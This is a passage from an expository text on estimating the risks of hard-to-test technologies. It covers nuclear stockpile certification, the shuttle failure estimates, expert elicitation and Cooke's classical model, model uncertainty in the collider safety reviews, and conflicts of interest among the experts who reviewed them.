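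In 2001 they began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which compares how far a weapon is from failing with how wrong the estimate of that distance might be. The method extends ordinary engineering practice. Suppose a lift cable has to hold 600 kilograms, and engineers' best estimate of its strength is 1,000 kilograms. The margin is 400 kilograms. If the cable might be 150 kilograms weaker than they think and the load 50 kilograms heavier, the uncertainty is 200 kilograms, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Some years later the estimated strength has fallen to 900 kilograms, and the engineers are less sure of it, so the total uncertainty has grown to 300 kilograms. The ratio is now 1, which means the cable could be on the point of failing if both the strength and the load are as bad as the engineers think they might be.

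The laboratories make this comparison for each critical stage in a weapon's operation. They look for a ratio well above 1 because their estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain. They can also track the ratio over time and replace an ageing part before it threatens performance.

The estimates draw on four kinds of evidence: records of past nuclear tests, new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, computer simulations, and the judgement of weapons designers. The records are especially important because they allow the simulations to be checked against real weapons. But the people who run the simulations adjust some settings until the results match past tests, so the match is weaker evidence than if the simulations had predicted those tests without such adjustments.

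### The National Academies' review

Congress asked the National Academies to examine the method. The National Research Council, their research arm, called it "sound and valuable" in the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* and recommended that the laboratories use it more. It also found that the simulations left out some physical processes and represented others crudely. Even the largest computers could not solve the best equations accurately enough. The laboratories had put most of their effort into one source of uncertainty, the values they fed into the programs. When a simulation disagreed with an experiment, they could not always tell whether the physics or the computing was at fault.

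The council wrote that comparison with experiment "is the only connection between a simulation and reality", which limits what the laboratories can claim. If a simulation matches 20 old experiments, the laboratories know roughly how large its errors were in those cases. To estimate its error in a new case, they have to judge how similar that case is to the old ones, and the council saw no way to do this without relying heavily on experts.

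The laboratories also had no agreed definition of how wide an uncertainty should be, so the same ratio could imply different risks. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1 leaves about a 16 per cent chance of failure when the uncertainty is one standard deviation, and about 2 per cent when it is two. An official who saw only the ratio could not tell which definition was used, so people one step removed from the work are as much at risk of overconfidence here as they were with missile accuracy.

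A single percentage can also mislead because it doesn't distinguish variation between devices from doubt about the physics. The council imagines two stockpiles, each with a 90 per cent figure attached. In the first, manufacturing varies, and nine devices in ten will work. In the second, the devices are all alike, and experts are 90 per cent confident that every one of them will work. Using two devices from the first stockpile raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. Using more devices from the second doesn't raise the chance at all, because if the experts are wrong about the physics, every device will fail. Doubt about the physics became harder to reduce after 1992. The council advised the laboratories to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using a method from probabilistic risk assessment, a field in which they already had expertise they were hardly using.

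Outsiders cannot repeat the calculations because much of the evidence is secret. The method is, or is becoming, a fixed procedure, but it is not public, which weakens the credibility it gains from following fixed rules. Most citizens and members of Congress have to trust the laboratories and the reviewers with clearance to check their work.

### Knowledge that may retire

The council also concluded that no one could reduce the method to "a black box of mathematical formulas". Designers judge which uncertainties to include and how large they are. Some of what they know may be impossible to write down.

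MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how nuclear weapons were developed and spread, drawing on designers' recollections. They concluded that tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and which words, equations and diagrams do not capture, is crucial to making the weapons. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to redo some of the work of invention, even if it had kept every document.

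This argument is about designing weapons, which takes more skill than maintaining them, but certification relies on the same people. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test turned 64 in 2026. Younger colleagues have the records and far better computers, but they have never predicted the outcome of a nuclear explosion and then seen the result. If that inexperience leads them to underestimate the uncertainties, the calculated ratio of margin to uncertainty will be too high, and the weapon will seem more reliable than it is.

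It is hard to say how serious the loss of tacit knowledge has been. MacKenzie and Spinardi described what would happen if weapons design stopped altogether, and the US government has tried to prevent that. *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production*, in the United States Code (2021), requires it to preserve the country's core skills in designing and certifying weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories teaching new scientists to maintain devices they can't test, and working out how to interpret old test data with modern physics. It is difficult to measure whether this training succeeds, because the decisive test would be a nuclear explosion. Some people would welcome its failure, since the erosion of tacit knowledge could help make disarmament hard to reverse (Ritchie, 2023, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*).

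### Why the warhead is easier to judge

Simulation is more trustworthy for warheads than for missile defence, even though physicists knew the relevant laws of nature in both cases. Knowing those laws helps more with a warhead, because whether it works is mostly a physical question. Whether a missile defence works also depends on software full of human conventions and on what the enemy does.

The bigger advantage is that the laboratories can compare their simulations with explosions of the same or very similar weapons. When officials proposed a new warhead, the National Research Council thought it could in principle be certified without a nuclear test, provided its design was "close" enough to tested ones. The council asked the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness. Aviation regulators make a similar judgement when they compare a new airliner with its predecessors. SDI could not be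 judged this way because it had no predecessors with a record of stopping large attacks.

Warheads change as materials age and suppliers disappear, and Gusterson reports that even a new glue in an old weapon can worry its designers. Small changes can add up, so a warhead could be close to last year's version but no longer very close to the one tested decades ago. If the laboratories lose confidence, they can say so in the yearly assessment of whether testing needs to resume. Testing could not settle similar doubts about SDI, because no government could order a realistic trial of it.

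Simulation can support only narrower claims about missile defence than about an ageing warhead, because an enemy planning an attack looks for what the designers have overlooked and can learn from every test the defender publishes. Analysts can still use it to check, for example, whether an interceptor is fast enough to reach a target on a known path. To estimate how much of a real attack the defence would stop, they have to guess the attacker's plans, and running the simulation more times does not make that guess more accurate.

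## When does expert judgement deserve trust?

Simulating a missile attack requires guesses about what the enemy will do, and officials usually ask experts for them. But experts can disagree enormously, even about a machine they work on every day. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, records that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

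### What the two figures rested on

The record of rocket failures supported an estimate near 1 in 100 for the shuttle. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He wrote that special care with parts and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure, so 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle was already fairly optimistic.

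The other record came from the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine on each mission, not counting known problems that engineers had yet to solve.

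The managers' figure had much weaker support. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes safety studies that NASA needed because a shuttle was going to carry a spacecraft containing plutonium. The first study found that boosters of this kind had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data, disregarded them, and then assigned risks with no quantitative justification. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed *Challenger* at 1 in 100,000.

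NASA officials argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply to a vehicle that carries people, for which "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials called their approach "engineering judgment" and contrasted it with the use of numerical probabilities. But the engineers' estimate was also a judgement, and Feynman wanted to know why it differed so much from the officials' estimate. Calling both figures judgement hid the fact that only the engineers' was anywhere near the record of failures.

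NASA had some reason to distrust calculation. According to Jones, a risk assessment for the Apollo programme put the chance of success at less than 5 per cent, and the agency's administrator ended such work because he feared the numbers would do "irreparable harm". Apollo then landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts, which would have been almost impossible if the true chance had been 5 per cent. Jones thinks alarm about the risk helped to make Apollo safe by making engineers extremely careful. Even if that one calculation was too pessimistic, it was no evidence that the shuttle's boosters would be thousands of times more reliable than earlier ones.

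Working engineers did not all agree either. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance that the engines would cause a failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but by the zero-failure calculation used for software, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 45, so this record cannot show which estimate was right.

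### The estimates in hindsight

Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Some managers may have thought the risk was higher than that. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official gives the agency's estimate before *Challenger* as 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the probability of two losses would have been one in 11,000. A study for NASA just after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at 1 in 78, according to the same article.

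NASA later used what it had learned in 30 years of flying to estimate how dangerous each stage of the shuttle programme had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell mainly after the two accidents, and by the end it was lower by almost a factor of ten. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports, from a newspaper's account of the results, a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12.

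| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | About 1 in 100 |
| Study for NASA just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| Actual losses, averaged over 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 9 to 1 in 12 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the last flights | 1 in 90 |

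If the later estimates are right, the engineers also underestimated the risk at the time by a factor of about ten. Their estimate of 1 in 100 is close to the final average partly because NASA made the later flights safer. NASA would also have been lucky to complete the first 24 flights without a loss, since the newspaper's figures imply only about a 7 per cent chance of doing so.

The later estimates benefit from knowing how both shuttles were lost. Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge from the model and found that a detailed risk assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have produced an estimate of about a fifth of the actual risk. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, careful analysts in 1986 might have estimated about 1 in 50, which is too low by a factor of five, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000.

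### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed a test for deciding when to trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong. Kahneman's first example was his own work as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each candidate, and still felt this after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

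Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that skilled intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory. It develops only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with the outcome.
- The person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were using cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein contrast the nurses with stock traders. If public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it, so a trader has no valid cue to learn.

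An expert's strong confidence doesn't show that either condition holds, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if that information is poor. An expert's skill may also cover only part of the job. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Most people who work on hard-to-test technologies meet the conditions for some of their judgements. Shuttle engineers ran engines on test stands and looked for cracks in the turbine blades, so they could learn what damages a blade. But before *Challenger*, they had no losses to learn from when estimating how often a whole shuttle would be lost. Reactor operators may likewise deal with hundreds of pump faults without ever seeing a core melt. Simulators give them practice, but only with accidents that the designers thought of.

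American weapons designers had both stable cues and practice until testing stopped. Missile defence is a worse setting for expert judgement because an enemy has a reason to break any pattern that the defenders learn. People have almost no practice with nuclear war and little reason to expect stable cues. AI researchers get quick feedback on how today's models behave, but this may teach them little about much more capable ones.

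Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

Something similar happened with the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints in its boosters. Hot gas had eroded the rings on several flights, but the shuttles came back safely, and managers took this as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has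 no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Each safe landing made the managers, who were already in MacKenzie's certainty trough, more confident, although they understood the joint no better than before.

### When a formula beats the expert

Experts who have learned the right cues may still combine them badly. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college or a return to crime. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

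Later reviews used a broader definition, in which a clinical prediction is one a person makes by weighing the evidence informally and a mechanical prediction comes from a fixed rule, such as an equation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl looked at 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

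*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical predictions did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The advantage is consistent but moderate, and in many studies the two methods were about equally good.

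One reason is that people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements to imitate how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no extra information, but it applied the same weights every time.

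A formula like Meehl's requires many past cases with both features and outcomes recorded. Ullian could use a simple mechanical rule, a count of failures, because 121 rockets had failed. Even so, Feynman had to judge how far to adjust the count for mature designs and careful inspection. NASA could reasonably argue that the shuttle belonged to a better reference class than old unmanned rockets, but it had no evidence that the correction should be so large. There are no outcomes from which to build a formula for meltdowns in a new type of reactor.

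Goldberg's equations are an exception because he could build them from the clinicians' answers alone. In principle, analysts could do the same for experts on an untested technology. This would make the judgements more consistent, but it would preserve any mistake the experts made every time. And Goldberg had test profiles from 861 patients, whereas experts on a new reactor may have only one design to judge.

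### Asking experts by a fixed procedure

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, review the evidence on how to do it well. People asked about the death rate for driving a car and then for riding a motorbike tend to give figures that are too close together, because the first answer acts as an anchor. Asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before a best estimate reduces this effect. Phrases such as "medium likelihood" mean different things to different experts, so numbers are safer. Practice questions with feedback can make experts less overconfident.

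The simplest way to combine estimates is to average them. Suppose a jar holds 250 marbles and two people guess 230 and 290. Their errors are 20 and 40, but their average guess, 260, is off by only 10. If they guess 260 and 300 instead, their average guess is off by 30, which is no better than the average of their individual errors. So averaging helps when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. Experts on a new technology often share training and models, so they may all be wrong in the same direction.

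Experts' estimates of very small probabilities are also hard to combine, because the result can depend heavily on which average the analyst chooses. The ordinary average of the managers' 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 is about 1 in 200. Some analysts prefer to average the logarithms, which gives about 1 in 3,200, a probability about 16 times smaller.

Experts can also discuss their answers. Discussion may expose mistakes in reasoning, but it can lead a group to adopt the view of its most confident member before anyone knows whether that person is right.

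### Cooke's classical model

A plain average gives a careful expert no more influence than a reckless one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, now known as the classical model, that weights experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. It has five steps:

1. The analyst asks each expert a set of seed questions, often about ten, on quantities from their field. The analyst knows the true values and the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below it, a middle value with a 50 per cent chance, and a high value with a 95 per cent chance.
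2. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well these percentages match the results.
3. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.
5. The experts answer the question of real interest in the same form, and the analyst takes a weighted average of their probability distributions.

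Imagine that Ana and Ben are experts on coastal flooding who each answer ten seed questions. Their three values divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth should fall in these intervals with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. For Ana, the truth falls in them one, four, four and one times, so the observed shares s are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For Ben it falls in them two, three, three and two times. The mismatch is

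I = Σ s ln(s/p),

which is 0.044 for Ana and 0.311 for Ben. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 0.89 and 6.22. The analyst looks these up in a standard statistical table, for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It gives the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That chance is the calibration score, 0.83 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben.

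The information score compares an expert with someone who treats every plausible answer as equally likely. Suppose the plausible answers to every question run from 0 to 100 on a suitable scale, and Ana always answers 30, 50 and 70 while Ben always answers 40, 50 and 60. The score is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives each interval and r is the share of the scale that the interval covers.

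| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Truth outside the 5-to-95 per cent range | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Ben's narrow ranges give him twice Ana's information score, but his calibration score is only an eighth of hers.

Now the analyst asks how high the largest wave to reach a power station in the next century will be. Ana's high value is 8 metres, so she sees a 5 per cent chance of a higher wave. Ben's middle value is 8 metres, so he sees a 50 per cent chance. The weighted probability is

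0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.14.

Equal weights would have given 27.5 per cent. The analyst repeats the calculation for other heights to get the whole combined distribution. If the calibration cut-off were above 0.10, Ben's answer would not count and the result would be 5 per cent. In a common version of the method, the analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions.

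### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

Analysts can seldom check answers to the questions they care about, so they test the method on seed questions. They use some of these to set the weights and hold back the rest to compare the weighted combination with a plain average. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies in a 2017 paper. The weighted combination had the better overall score in 26 of them, which would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 times. Its calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than the plain average's, but its much narrower ranges gave it the better overall score. An earlier check of 14 studies by the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage for the weighted combination.

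Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that an expert can do well on seed questions by being skilled at expressing uncertainty, without knowing much about the subject. In the example, Ben may understand waves better than Ana. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration on the seed questions fails to carry over to the real one. Rae and Alexander point out that this dispute was still going on 25 years after Cooke first presented the method. Colson and Cooke's results can't settle it, because the held-back questions were also seed questions. Cooke's reply is more convincing if the seed questions closely resemble the real one. Records of past wave heights can supply fairly similar questions for a forecast of future waves, but no such record exists for disasters caused by future AI systems.

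Ten seed questions also cannot test an expert's estimates of very small probabilities, though they can show whether too many true values fall outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges. To check whether events that an expert calls one-in-10,000 are that rare, an analyst would need about 30,000 such events, just as software testers need many hours of testing to confirm a very low failure rate.

### Is anyone an expert at estimating risk?

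Rae and Alexander ask whether "risk estimation experts" exist. People often use "expert" for someone whose opinion gets extra weight because of their credentials, but it can also mean someone who makes unusually accurate forecasts. An expert might forecast better because they have private information, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting in general.

There is little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people. Insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging death rates, even though they worked with such data. Rowe and George Wright reviewed eight other studies comparing experts' and lay people's risk estimates, and none had measured whether the estimates were accurate. Forecasting tournaments, including some about AI, can identify people who do well on questions whose answers are soon known. But Rae and Alexander argue that only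 past performance can identify a good forecaster, and that rare disasters provide too few cases to judge it by.

Rae and Alexander conclude that the evidence does not support the assumption that experts estimate risk better than other people. This is fair as a judgement of credentials, but a lack of good studies doesn't show that experts have no skill. The shuttle engineers' risk estimates were much closer to the truth than their managers' were. Rae and Alexander themselves think it plausible that experts deserve special standing on well-understood local causes. For example, scientists have far better grounds for predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet than anyone has for predicting how governments will respond.

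More elaborate procedures don't solve the problem. Rae and Alexander cite a survey of more than 30 papers that studied accidents at sea by putting expert opinions into networks of linked probabilities. Most claimed that this method reduced bias or was more objective, but none offered evidence that it made the estimates more accurate. The same doubt applies to AI risk models that depend on experts' answers.

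Rae and Alexander suggest that an expert who gives a probability for a failure too rare to observe is really endorsing the design and the process that produced it. Such an endorsement can still be useful if the expert explains it. Feynman, for example, thought highly of the shuttle's flight software. He gave no failure rate for it, but he explained that a separate group tried to find faults in each new version, and that everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. A reader who disagrees can check whether the group really worked that way.

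### What experts know without a probability

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight and that the O-rings might not seal. Jones writes that the launch procedure required quantitative data, not just engineers' concerns, to cancel a flight. The engineers had no such data and could not say how likely a failure was, but they could explain how cold might cause one, and a mechanism can be much easier to check than a probability. At a televised hearing a few weeks later, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, cooled it in iced water and showed that it did not spring back when he released it.

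Experts can also name a danger that an analysis has left out. A 1995 risk assessment put the chance of critical damage on a shuttle mission at 1 in 145, but the National Research Council pointed out that it did not include orbital debris. On some missions, debris and meteoroids together nearly doubled the risk. An engineer who noticed the omission could improve the estimate without having a view about the total risk.

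Dangers that nobody has noticed are harder to allow for, but experts can at least say how new a design is. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several rockets with the portion due to known risks. The early rate was about ten times that portion for the Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were roughly equal for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. An engineer who knows how much of a new rocket comes from a proven one has some basis for deciding how much to allow for unnoticed dangers.

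Finally, an expert may be able to show that a model cannot support the claims people make with it. NASA had a formula for predicting how far hot gas would erode an O-ring. It relied on a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some data points were twice the value the curve predicted while others were half. Feynman concluded that erosion twice as deep as predicted would be no surprise, even if everything else in the formula was correct. Gas had also leaked past some rings, which showed that a ring could fail without eroding all the way through. Even a perfect prediction of erosion could therefore miss a failure of this kind.

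## What if the argument behind the number is wrong?

Feynman's criticism of NASA's O-ring formula is an example of model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument or model behind a number is sound. This doubt matters most when the number is very small.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors cannot allow for every mistake they might have made, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader has to add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

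P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

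Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. For larger risks, the correction may be trivial. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's calculations, model and underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew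 that radioactive decay produces heat.

The frequency of such errors is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who also have strong reasons to calculate correctly, make dosing errors in 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Neither case closely resembles a safety review written by physicists. Physicists may make fewer errors, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. These rates make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw plausible, but they don't measure how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed.

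### The collider reviews

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could test for this safely, so physicists pointed out that the Moon and stars have long survived being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike them at higher energies than any collider can reach.

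The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is evidence that a collider is safe only to the extent that the two kinds of collision are alike, just as software tests without failures are evidence only to the extent that they resemble real use. Debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon moves fast, while a collider's head-on collisions can leave slower debris, which is more likely to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State allowed for this difference and put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of operation.

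That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the wider safety argument. If such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues treat this as proof that experts can miss an important flaw. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so this flaw had not been hiding a large danger.

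Physicists changed their reasons for thinking that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN posed no danger. According to the legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, they said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, theorists showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no experiment had confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. CERN commissioned more work, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a paper that did not rely on evaporation alone.

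To illustrate what would make the remaining risk acceptable, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

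The LHC has caused no disaster since it started up in 2008, but that doesn't fully answer whether it is safe, because in one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios a black hole would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth. They used observations of old stars to rule out such scenarios.

### Are the figures invented?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky heard this argument at a conference. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he accepts that the LHC papers might be wrong, but objects to the "air of authority given to these numbers pulled out of thin air". He also thinks no new physics paper could answer the argument, because someone could always say that it might be wrong too. He would rather debate whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument is less than certain, because people would then consider the rule's downsides.

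One reply is that rough numbers can still improve on intuition. Slate Star Codex's *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) uses a standard puzzle about how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Most doctors say about 80 per cent, but the answer is 7.8 per cent. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease is could guess the rate, do the arithmetic and still get closer to the answer than she would by intuition. This works if her guess is wrong by less than a factor of ten, and the guesses about the LHC could easily be wrong by more.

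A better reply is to vary the guesses and see which conclusions survive, as one of the blog's readers recommended. Here is the result for a report that puts a risk at one in a billion:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91 million |
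| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

The total varies so much that nobody should quote "one in a million" as the risk from a collider, so Yudkowsky's objection to that estimate holds. But the total is higher than the report's figure in every row, so his objection doesn't justify going back to one in a billion. Anyone defending that figure has to argue that the two guesses multiply to much less than one in a billion, and few safety reports attempt this.

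He admits to an inconsistency of his own. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the LHC does, yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and get only about one wrong.

### Experts with a stake

A judge asked to stop an experiment like this needs expert advice, but Johnson points out that the people qualified to give it often want the experiment to go ahead. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety in 2008 were from CERN's theory division. One of them was Mangano, whose paper with Giddings was the basis of the review. Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN while he worked on the paper. John Ellis, another member, later called the safety reviews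 "a foregone conclusion", though he agreed that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

CERN also avoided giving probabilities. Its chief scientific officer told a reporter that officials were instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. Porter found that officials often turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them, but these physicists had a reason to avoid them, since critics could multiply even a tiny probability by the population of the Earth. Johnson adds that the public may mistake an upper limit on a risk for an estimate of it.

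He suggests two ways for judges to assess such a review without redoing the physics. They can ask whether the reviewers' careers depend on the answer, how their community treats dissent, and how many debatable choices the argument requires. They can also compare what the experts say about their own project with what they say about other risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall considered the danger from the LHC negligible, but she recognised a tension between this and her comments on the financial crisis. There she wrote that even unlikely events need attention if their impact could be large enough, and that experts have conflicts of interest.

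These tests can give a judge reason to trust a review less, but they cannot show that the experiment is dangerous, and Johnson doesn't claim that they do. Randall's two views may also be compatible, since traders change their behaviour in response to a financial model and particles don't respond to a physicist's theory. Judges would need to be particularly careful with Johnson's advice to be suspicious of complexity. A longer chain of steps is usually weaker because any step can fail, but an argument can also be long because it includes separate reasons for the same conclusion, which make the conclusion more secure.

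### How confidence limits a claim

Engineers have the same problem when they put an expert's claim about one component into the safety case for a whole plant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. During the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident its software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, they could claim a failure rate of once in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

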